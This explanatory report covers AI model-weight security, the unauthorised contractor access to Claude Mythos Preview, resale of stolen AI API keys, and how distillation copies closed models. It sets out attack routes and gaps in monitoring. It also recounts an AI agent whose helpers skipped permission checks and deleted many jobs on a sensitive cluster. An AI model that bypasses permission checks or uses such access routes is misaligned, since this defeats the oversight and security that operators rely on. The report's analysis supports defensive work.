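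Nobody has published the assessments, so outsiders can't see who made them or how. RAND didn't design its security levels as a certification scheme and warned that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial.

Still, the claim fits what Anthropic had already admitted. In an appendix to its August 2026 Risk Report, which ai.rud.is summarises, Anthropic described the attackers it tries to keep out under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its own standard for protecting its more capable models, which is separate from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop those insiders and governments.

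The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, a rule that only approved programs can run, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Several of RAND's priorities are therefore in place in some form. Confidential computing is not among the ten, although Anthropic may use it without listing it. The company blacked out caveats on six of the controls without saying which six. An outsider can't tell whether the limit on outgoing data is closer to ten gigabytes a day, at which a theft would take months, or ten terabytes, at which it would take hours.

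Anthropic expects guarding its weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computing sites at providers whose security varies and because it thinks AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. It also points out that stealing the weights becomes more attractive if customer checks and measures against distillation make unrestricted answers harder to get by other means.

The same report describes an incident that raises doubts about monitoring. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and neither Anthropic's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. The company found out only because one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the helpers from skipping permission checks, but its after-the-fact monitoring still misses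 some employees and some work on sensitive clusters. Although the incident didn't involve weights, it suggests that someone who copied data quietly, without breaking anything, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

These admissions are valuable partly because a company has little reason to invent them. The reassuring parts deserve less weight because Anthropic wrote the report about itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review but did not, and that Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July 2026.

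Anthropic guards some models more heavily than others. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* includes controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the public from the most dangerous capabilities, because an old model adds little to what others can already download.

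OpenAI and Google have published comparable policies, which describe targets more than results. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches what the company calls High capability. It describes the controls in general terms, such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, so it is hard to translate into a RAND level. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is easier to compare because it uses RAND's scale. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. A company that meets the SL2 target could still be vulnerable to theft by a state or a disgruntled employee.

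### The dispute over sophisticated insiders

Anthropic narrowed its standard in May 2025, about a week before it announced that Claude Opus 4 would be its first model with ASL-3 protections. The revised policy left out "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request access to the systems that process weights, but still covered "basic" insiders, who don't have that access.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He also thought the exclusion might apply to a significant share of the company's technical staff. Anthropic's position was that protection against sophisticated insiders belonged to its higher safety levels, and that it would develop this protection as it prepared for those levels. The August 2026 report shows that the exclusion was still in place more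 than a year later.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower promise. Claude runs in data centres that belong to large cloud companies, and he thought powerful people inside those companies could get at the weights, even though the standard is meant to protect against corporate spies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections apply everywhere Anthropic deploys its models, including the clouds, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Without those details, the dispute could not be settled in public.

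Under RAND's definitions, a developer has to plan for insiders at SL3 but not at SL2. A standard that leaves out the insiders with the most access therefore falls short of SL3 in that respect, which may be part of what Rosen meant by "not even fully". Anthropic has some protection against these insiders, though it declines to promise that it is enough. Approval by two people, for example, makes it harder for one employee to act alone.

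That seems more honest than a promise Anthropic couldn't keep. Greenblatt's complaint about timing is still a good one, because a standard does little to constrain a company that can relax it when the deadline arrives. The excluded group also matters. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and both LLaMA and Miqu leaked after people received copies with permission.

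### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

RAND doesn't estimate how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research, but its lists of measures give some idea. At SL4, a researcher would work on a locked-down machine with only approved software, keep her own devices away from the systems that hold the weights, and send her requests through special hardware. Someone might have to review some of her actions before they took effect. The developer would run integrity tests on employees, vet its investors, and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

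SL5 would further require supervision of everyone who enters the rooms with the weights, and the developer would have to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system failed, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. AI research depends on many people trying many things quickly, and many of these measures would slow each attempt. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture, including whether they would help enough to justify the damage.

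Some of the security work also takes years. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that no available defence would protect an internet-connected model against a determined top-level state. The missing defences might take around five years to develop and install. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, contrasts the years needed for secure data centres and supply chains with the months between major advances in AI. A developer that starts this work only once it has a model worth stealing will leave that model without adequate protection for a long time.

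If only one company takes on the burden of stronger security, it might fall behind its competitors, and a state could still get a similar capability by stealing a model from a rival with weaker security. This is the best argument for common rules. Arnold thinks that companies near superhuman AI should be treated as strategic national assets, and that Amodei's proposal to make them disclose their safety tests and plans would be useful but far from enough. Companies already have strong reasons to prevent theft, as supporters of light regulation point out, but those reasons reflect only their own losses, and a stolen model could do much more harm to everyone else.

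Several people who favour government help say that companies need things they can't buy. Rosen argues that developers need the government's specialised expertise and its classified assessments of what foreign intelligence services can do. RAND also expects that reaching SL5 would require help from national-security agencies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence work at the National Security Agency, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

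Government involvement wouldn't guarantee that the weights are secure. The breaches RAND cites include the theft of hacking tools from the CIA and the National Security Agency, both of which had classified intelligence, vetted staff and far more experience with spies than any AI company. Developers can already keep fewer copies of the weights, restrict who can reach them and limit outgoing data without government help. Those steps would make theft harder for criminals and ordinary insiders, even if a top-priority state operation could still succeed.

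## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview and the trade in stolen API keys

A working login or API key is enough to use a closed model without getting past the defences around its weights, and contractors, customers and vendors all have such credentials. Outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced it. Criminals also run subscription services that resell access to other people's accounts.

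### What Project Glasswing was meant to buy

Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it was holding Mythos Preview back. It thought AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expected this capability to reach others before long, possibly including people who would misuse it. Project Glasswing was an attempt to let defenders use this capability first.

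The announcement named eleven outside partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

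The delay was valuable because, once a defender finds a flaw, the software's maintainers need time to write a fix and users need time to install it. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaw, but couldn't use it against anyone who had installed the fix. Anthropic described a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The maintainers had fixed it before the announcement. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without helping attackers now.

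Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. This count comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners had repaired. Anthropic also said that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. A head start of a few months could therefore cover only the most urgent repairs.

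Anthropic did not publish a full list of Glasswing's members, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right ones. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* cites an Axios report that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical systems, had no access to the model, though the National Security Agency was already using it. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access to its strongest cyber capabilities. Security teams can apply for these tiers, and Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members into one of them.

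### How the Discord group got in

On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model since the first day. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models.

The group apparently needed a login and the model's internet address. The login came from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the members guessed the address from the way Anthropic formats the addresses of its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they knew this format from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

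A server should check whether the account making a request has permission to use the particular model requested, so that guessing a restricted model's address isn't enough to use it. The contractor's login was presumably valid, so the likely fault is that nothing limited it to the models the contractor needed for work. The published reports don't establish which check was missing.

Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person, who supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but much weaker evidence of what the group had done with it. The source said that members used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity, but someone close to the group had an obvious reason to say so.

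David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and the group needed a contractor among its members to get in. But a state could try to recruit or bribe a contractor, which RAND considers realistic even for attackers with far fewer resources.

### One incident or two

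Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an incident that sounds similar. The Next Web and ai.rud.is both summarise it, but neither links the incident to the Discord group.

| | Press reports, April 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A few members of a Discord group, at least one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | A contractor's login and a guessed address | An API key, obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform |
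| System affected | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment, separate from the API that customers use |
| Period | From 7 April until at least the time of Bloomberg's report | Several weeks in all, about two of them for Mythos Preview |
| Other models | Other unreleased models, according to the group | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| End | Group reportedly still had access | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it |

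The Discord case and the incident in the Risk Report are probably the same. Both involve contractors who reached Mythos Preview through a vendor in April, and the two weeks of exposure described in the Risk Report match the 14 days between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. Other models were exposed for longer, which fits the group's claim that it could use several. If the Discord case were separate, Anthropic would have omitted a widely reported breach from the main text of a report that covers those months and describes a very similar breach. Anthropic might have put the case in an appendix or a redacted passage, but that seems less likely.

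The accounts of how the outsiders got in may differ less than they seem to. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* had already reported in April that outsiders exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys. A journalist might call a key "credentials", and someone with a key would still need the model's name or address. But Hackread links those keys to security-testing vendors, while the Risk Report concerns data-labelling vendors.

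The timing is harder to reconcile. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, at least two days after Anthropic had told Bloomberg it was investigating. If Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes, his statement was out of date, quite possibly because he was relaying Bloomberg's earlier report. Alternatively, Anthropic may have counted the 90 minutes from when it confirmed the problem, not from when it first heard the claim. If there were two incidents, outsiders reached the model by two routes in its first month, and Anthropic may have closed only one of them within 90 minutes.

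### What the access gave and what it withheld

For those two weeks, the users could prompt Mythos Preview and keep its answers. They never had the weights, so they couldn't remove its refusals, train it further or run it on their own computers. They could share the login or key with friends, but cancelling it would cut off everyone using it, whereas Meta could not disable the leaked copies of LLaMA.

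Revoking access doesn't take back what people already got from the model. Someone who gets a working attack program on the second day of access can still use it a year later against any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Two weeks is long enough to get one, since Anthropic employees without security training had asked the model for such programs in the evening and found them finished in the morning.

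Stolen access can also leave records on the developer's servers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed the logs of the April incident and judged the risk to be low. He agreed that it was unlikely anyone had used the key to work on biological weapons, and said his main worry would be distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the copying model. Reaching that number in two weeks would take about 700 transcripts a day, which is easy for a script but far more than a few people would produce by building websites. Anthropic should be able to tell from the logs which of these happened, but outsiders can't see them.

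Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable models in the cases it covers, from December 2025 to August 2026. It credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. That explanation may not apply to the contractors' connection, where at least one important set of safeguards was off.

### The missing safeguards

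The missing biology filters on the contractors' connection were part of a much larger failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any of the platforms where people outside Anthropic talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts.

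Anthropic still had transcripts, and it later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search them for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from people Anthropic had asked to test Mythos Preview's limits. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having spotted the worst transcripts among millions.

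Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have taken a job at one of its vendors. The job would have given them unfiltered answers on biology without their having to steal anything. However, the contractors who stole the key gained access to stronger models than their work required.

It is less clear which filters against cyberattacks were running. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it still had to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. Glasswing's members also needed the model to find flaws and test attacks, which a strict filter would have prevented. The restriction on who could use the model, which the group got around, was therefore probably the main protection against cyberattacks.

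### The resale market

Most stolen access is to models that anyone can pay to use. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes findings that Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, released in November 2026. Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies' cloud accounts, while others run "LLM Mixers", which collect the stolen access and sell it to subscribers.

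One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, so Google's researchers think the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls on a single victim's account in less than eight hours, or over 17 calls a second. The calls cost about $2 each and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, as much as Jet Night would take in from more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

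These figures suggest that thieves sell access for far less than it costs the victim. They have an incentive to use a key as heavily as possible before someone cancels it. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the intrusions and revoked their keys. Revoking keys interrupts service, but a mixer with other victims' keys can resume it.

Thieves find keys in several ways:

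- One group collected keys that programmers had accidentally published on GitHub, then tested them with requests too small to trigger an alert.
- Another set up a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active login token.
- In one attack, the intruder used a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.
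- Most often the thieves start with stolen credentials for a company's cloud account. In several cases they then switched on AI services that the company had turned off.

Through the last method, a company can receive a huge AI bill without having used AI. It also makes credentials for ordinary cloud accounts more valuable to thieves. According to SecurityBrief US, Google had already reported in September that average prices for stolen AI-related accounts had more than doubled during the year, and that demand for access to Gemini, Claude and several coding tools had risen sharply. Programs that steal passwords from infected computers now also look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

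Automation speeds up credential theft. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that one attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Not all of these would have opened an AI account, but an attacker with thousands to try needs only a few that do.

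A stolen key works only for the models its owner may use, which limits the threat this trade poses to a restricted model. If the permission checks worked, an ordinary customer's key would not have given access to Mythos Preview, but a Glasswing member's key might have. Members could use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's API, and these thieves most often start with cloud accounts. Help Net Security doesn't say which models Jet Night's subscribers could use, so Jet Night's advertising is poor evidence that a restricted model was ever for sale.

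Detection may also be harder for a restricted model. A victim of Jet Night's suppliers soon notices a bill for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a few people building websites with a vendor's key add very little to its bill. Anthropic learned of the April incident from an outside tip. It is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly so that it can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a stolen key or account against the customer's own systems and staff, and caught several of them only by looking for such patterns. Some customers have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which they would have to give up.

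### OpenCode and the meaning of "distillation attack"

OpenCode is an open-source coding tool that works with many companies' models. It described an October 2026 breach as a distillation attack, but that description is disputed, partly over what the term means. Anthropic's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, requires someone to collect a model's outputs systematically and without authorisation, by getting around the developer's controls, to train a separate model.

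A breach and a large number of requests do not meet that standard on their own. Jet Night's supplier made half a million calls in a few hours, and its purpose was resale. A transcript of a long coding task can include dozens of calls. At 50 calls each, the supplier's traffic would amount to 10,000 transcripts, about the volume Anthropic associates with a successful distillation attack. But the subscribers may only have wanted cheap help with their own work.

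Better evidence would be a record of who received the answers, or a pattern of questions that fits training but not ordinary use. Even then, both explanations can be true. A mixer relays requests and answers between its subscribers and the model, so its operator could save copies and sell them to someone training a model. A thief can also obtain transcripts without querying the model, as the attacker in the Fireworks case did by copying Cursor's recorded coding sessions.

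OpenCode's label is therefore justified only if there is evidence that someone collected the answers for training. If the intruders queried models through accounts that weren't theirs, "stolen access" accurately describes that part, whatever they wanted the answers for. The distinction matters in practice because cancelling the keys ends a reseller's supply but doesn't stop anyone from training a model on answers already collected.

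## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor that has collected a closed model's answers still has to train its own model on them. In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The two can differ in size and architecture.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation takes its name from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Before writing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the teacher, the model being copied, is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns "mat" a probability of 70%, "floor" 20%, "sofa" 9% and "moon" 1%. An ordinary text that continues with "mat" would show the student, the model being trained, only that "mat" came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "floor" would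 have been reasonable and "moon" odd. Researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge".

The unlikely tokens have little effect on training unless the developer softens the probabilities. To do that, it divides each score *z* by a number *T*, called the temperature:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At *T* = 2, the four probabilities in the example become about 50%, 27%, 18% and 6%. Training then reduces a quantity called the loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

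*L* = α *T*² KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + (1 − α) CE(*y*, *q*₁).

Here *p* and *q* are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. CE is the usual penalty for failing to predict the true next token *y*, calculated from the student's unsoftened probabilities *q*₁. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the student follows the teacher rather than the original text. The factor *T*² compensates for softening, which weakens the training signal.

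### Learning from text alone

A developer that owns both models can calculate this loss. An outside customer usually can't, because the API returns text and withholds the full probabilities. The customer can only train the student to predict the teacher's text, token by token:

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. Most people now mean this when they say "distillation". Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers the term "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

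A single answer reveals less than the probabilities behind it, but many answers to the same prompt can be used to estimate them. If the teacher finished the cat sentence 1,000 times, it would write "mat" about 700 times and "floor" about 200 times, so a student trained on all these answers would move towards the same 70% and 20%. On average, the loss on text sampled from the teacher equals KL(*p* ‖ *q*) at *T* = 1 plus a constant that the student can't change. With unlimited answers, training on them would therefore have the same goal as training on the probabilities. In practice a copier gets only a few answers to each prompt, and the developer may have shortened or altered them.

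A company that copies a model this way typically works through five steps:

1. It chooses the skills it wants and gathers many tasks that use them.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final result.
4. It fine-tunes its own pretrained model on the rest.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

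The teacher model can provide grades as well as answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, and these grades could serve as the scores for reinforcement learning.

### What the student learns

Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, are especially useful for copying a model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested them on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model solved 0.76% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test before training, and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on traces from small or mid-sized GPT, Claude and Gemini models, it solved 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH test, it solved 12% to 16% with traces and 11% with answers alone.

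Some of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning the answer format. Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model scores about 78%, so a model of that size can solve most of these problems. The student seems to have learned from the traces to lay out its steps and finish with an answer, but it gained much less of the skill that harder problems need.

A student model that already has a skill may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.4% on a set of 500 maths problems before distillation from a model twice its size, and 67.8% afterwards. When it was trained on the teacher's answers without the reasoning, its score fell to 31.4%. The experiment used one random seed and a teacher from the same model family. A stronger or less closely related teacher might have helped more.

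The size of the student model also limits what it can learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores of several Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, its reasoning model. The scores are from AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
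| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general, especially at recalling facts.

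A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion weights. Most students improved, but some got worse, and the effect of the gap between teacher and student varied by task. Anyone copying a model this way therefore needs researchers who can work out which answers help.

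### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of exchanges, where an exchange is one request and the model's reply. Its February post covered three companies. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including those three. All the figures are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
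|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

Copying can quickly follow a model's release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's first campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

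Some companies also used their own customers' requests as prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and replayed their sessions through Claude afterwards. Customer requests give a copier a wide range of realistic tasks, but these requests also contained names, company data and working passwords that the customers had never agreed to send to Anthropic.

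Outsiders can't check these attributions. Anthropic bases them on network addresses, payment patterns and account data, and says the data in one case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but inventing such detailed claims outright would be risky.

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Their joint advisory lists the models that several of the companies allegedly used and the capabilities they wanted to copy, such as coding, legal work and written-out reasoning.

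Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek issued during 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b for Moonshot. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so training on its answers would not by itself require unauthorised access.

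### Two counts for Alibaba

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The September figure of 151 million covers May to July.

Both counts cover 1 May to 5 June, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The combined total is between 151 million, if the later count includes everything in the earlier one, and about 180 million, if they have no exchanges in common.

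The increase is also plausible. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. If the September count includes all of those exchanges, the other 122 million took place in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, at about 2.2 million a day. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. The campaign seems to have grown after the letter, although Anthropic may also have identified more of the earlier traffic by September.

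The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter mentions almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, while the September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### How much text is 151 million exchanges?

At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would contain about 0.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reportedly pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so Alibaba's haul would be about 2% of that. (V3 belongs to a different company and serves here only as a yardstick.)

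The result depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 for the February campaigns. The same range would raise Alibaba's total to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 26% of V3's pretraining data. Much of that might be repetition, because a coding agent often resends the whole conversation with each request. The amount of new text from Claude could be far smaller than either estimate.

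Even 2% could matter a great deal after pretraining. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge from a huge amount of varied text. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to apply that knowledge, for instance by planning a long coding task and checking its own work. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, according to Interconnects. Alibaba's 0.3 trillion would be 75 times DeepSeek's total and 15 times Olmo 3's, so it could discard most of the answers and still have plenty.

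### How much of Chinese progress does copying explain?

The three agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of these companies' development. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

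The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures that outsiders could check.

The size of the campaigns is good evidence that the companies find Claude's answers useful, but a company might make millions of requests because the answers save it a little money on each task.

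None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi had not replied by publication (NDTV Profit, *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*).

China's commerce ministry called the U.S. accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. An analysis from Fudan University suggests that Washington has used the issue to align its own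 agencies and lawmakers.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But the ministry's statement doesn't address the fake accounts, and a neutral technique doesn't excuse getting the data by fraud. Whether the companies broke the rules is also separate from how much they gained.

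Independent researchers mostly think that copying helps but doesn't explain everything. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the computing needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and copying probably can't close a gap that large. If "several-fold" means three to five times, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to between two and just over three times. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and some of it comes from small student models and narrow tests.

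Lambert doubted in February that distillation was crucial, and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. The September report attributes about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks, so his judgement about the effect doesn't cover the activity now alleged. His other objection still applies, which is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a student model has to generate its own attempts and learn from them.

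*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mainly give a student model a start on problems it can't yet solve, and that the large gains come afterwards from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without copying another model's reasoning, though less efficiently. If American companies cut off access, Chinese ones could pay experts to write examples, as American developers already do. The researcher has some stake in the question, since Zyphra also distils from other companies' models.

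*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives experimental support for the point about a student's own attempts. The student could consult a stronger model during training but had to work alone in the test. It succeeded on 55.4% of tasks after imitating the stronger model's answers, and on 59.8% when training instead used that help to score its own attempts. A student's own attempts include its mistakes, and a strong teacher's answers rarely show how to fix them. The teacher still mattered, because a version that learned only from the student's unaided successes reached 52.1%.

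The argument from reinforcement learning is also incomplete. The Zyphra researcher says the hard part is building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to check the results. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build such practice environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge answers. If Anthropic is right, losing Claude would slow both companies' reinforcement learning too, although they could use another model instead.

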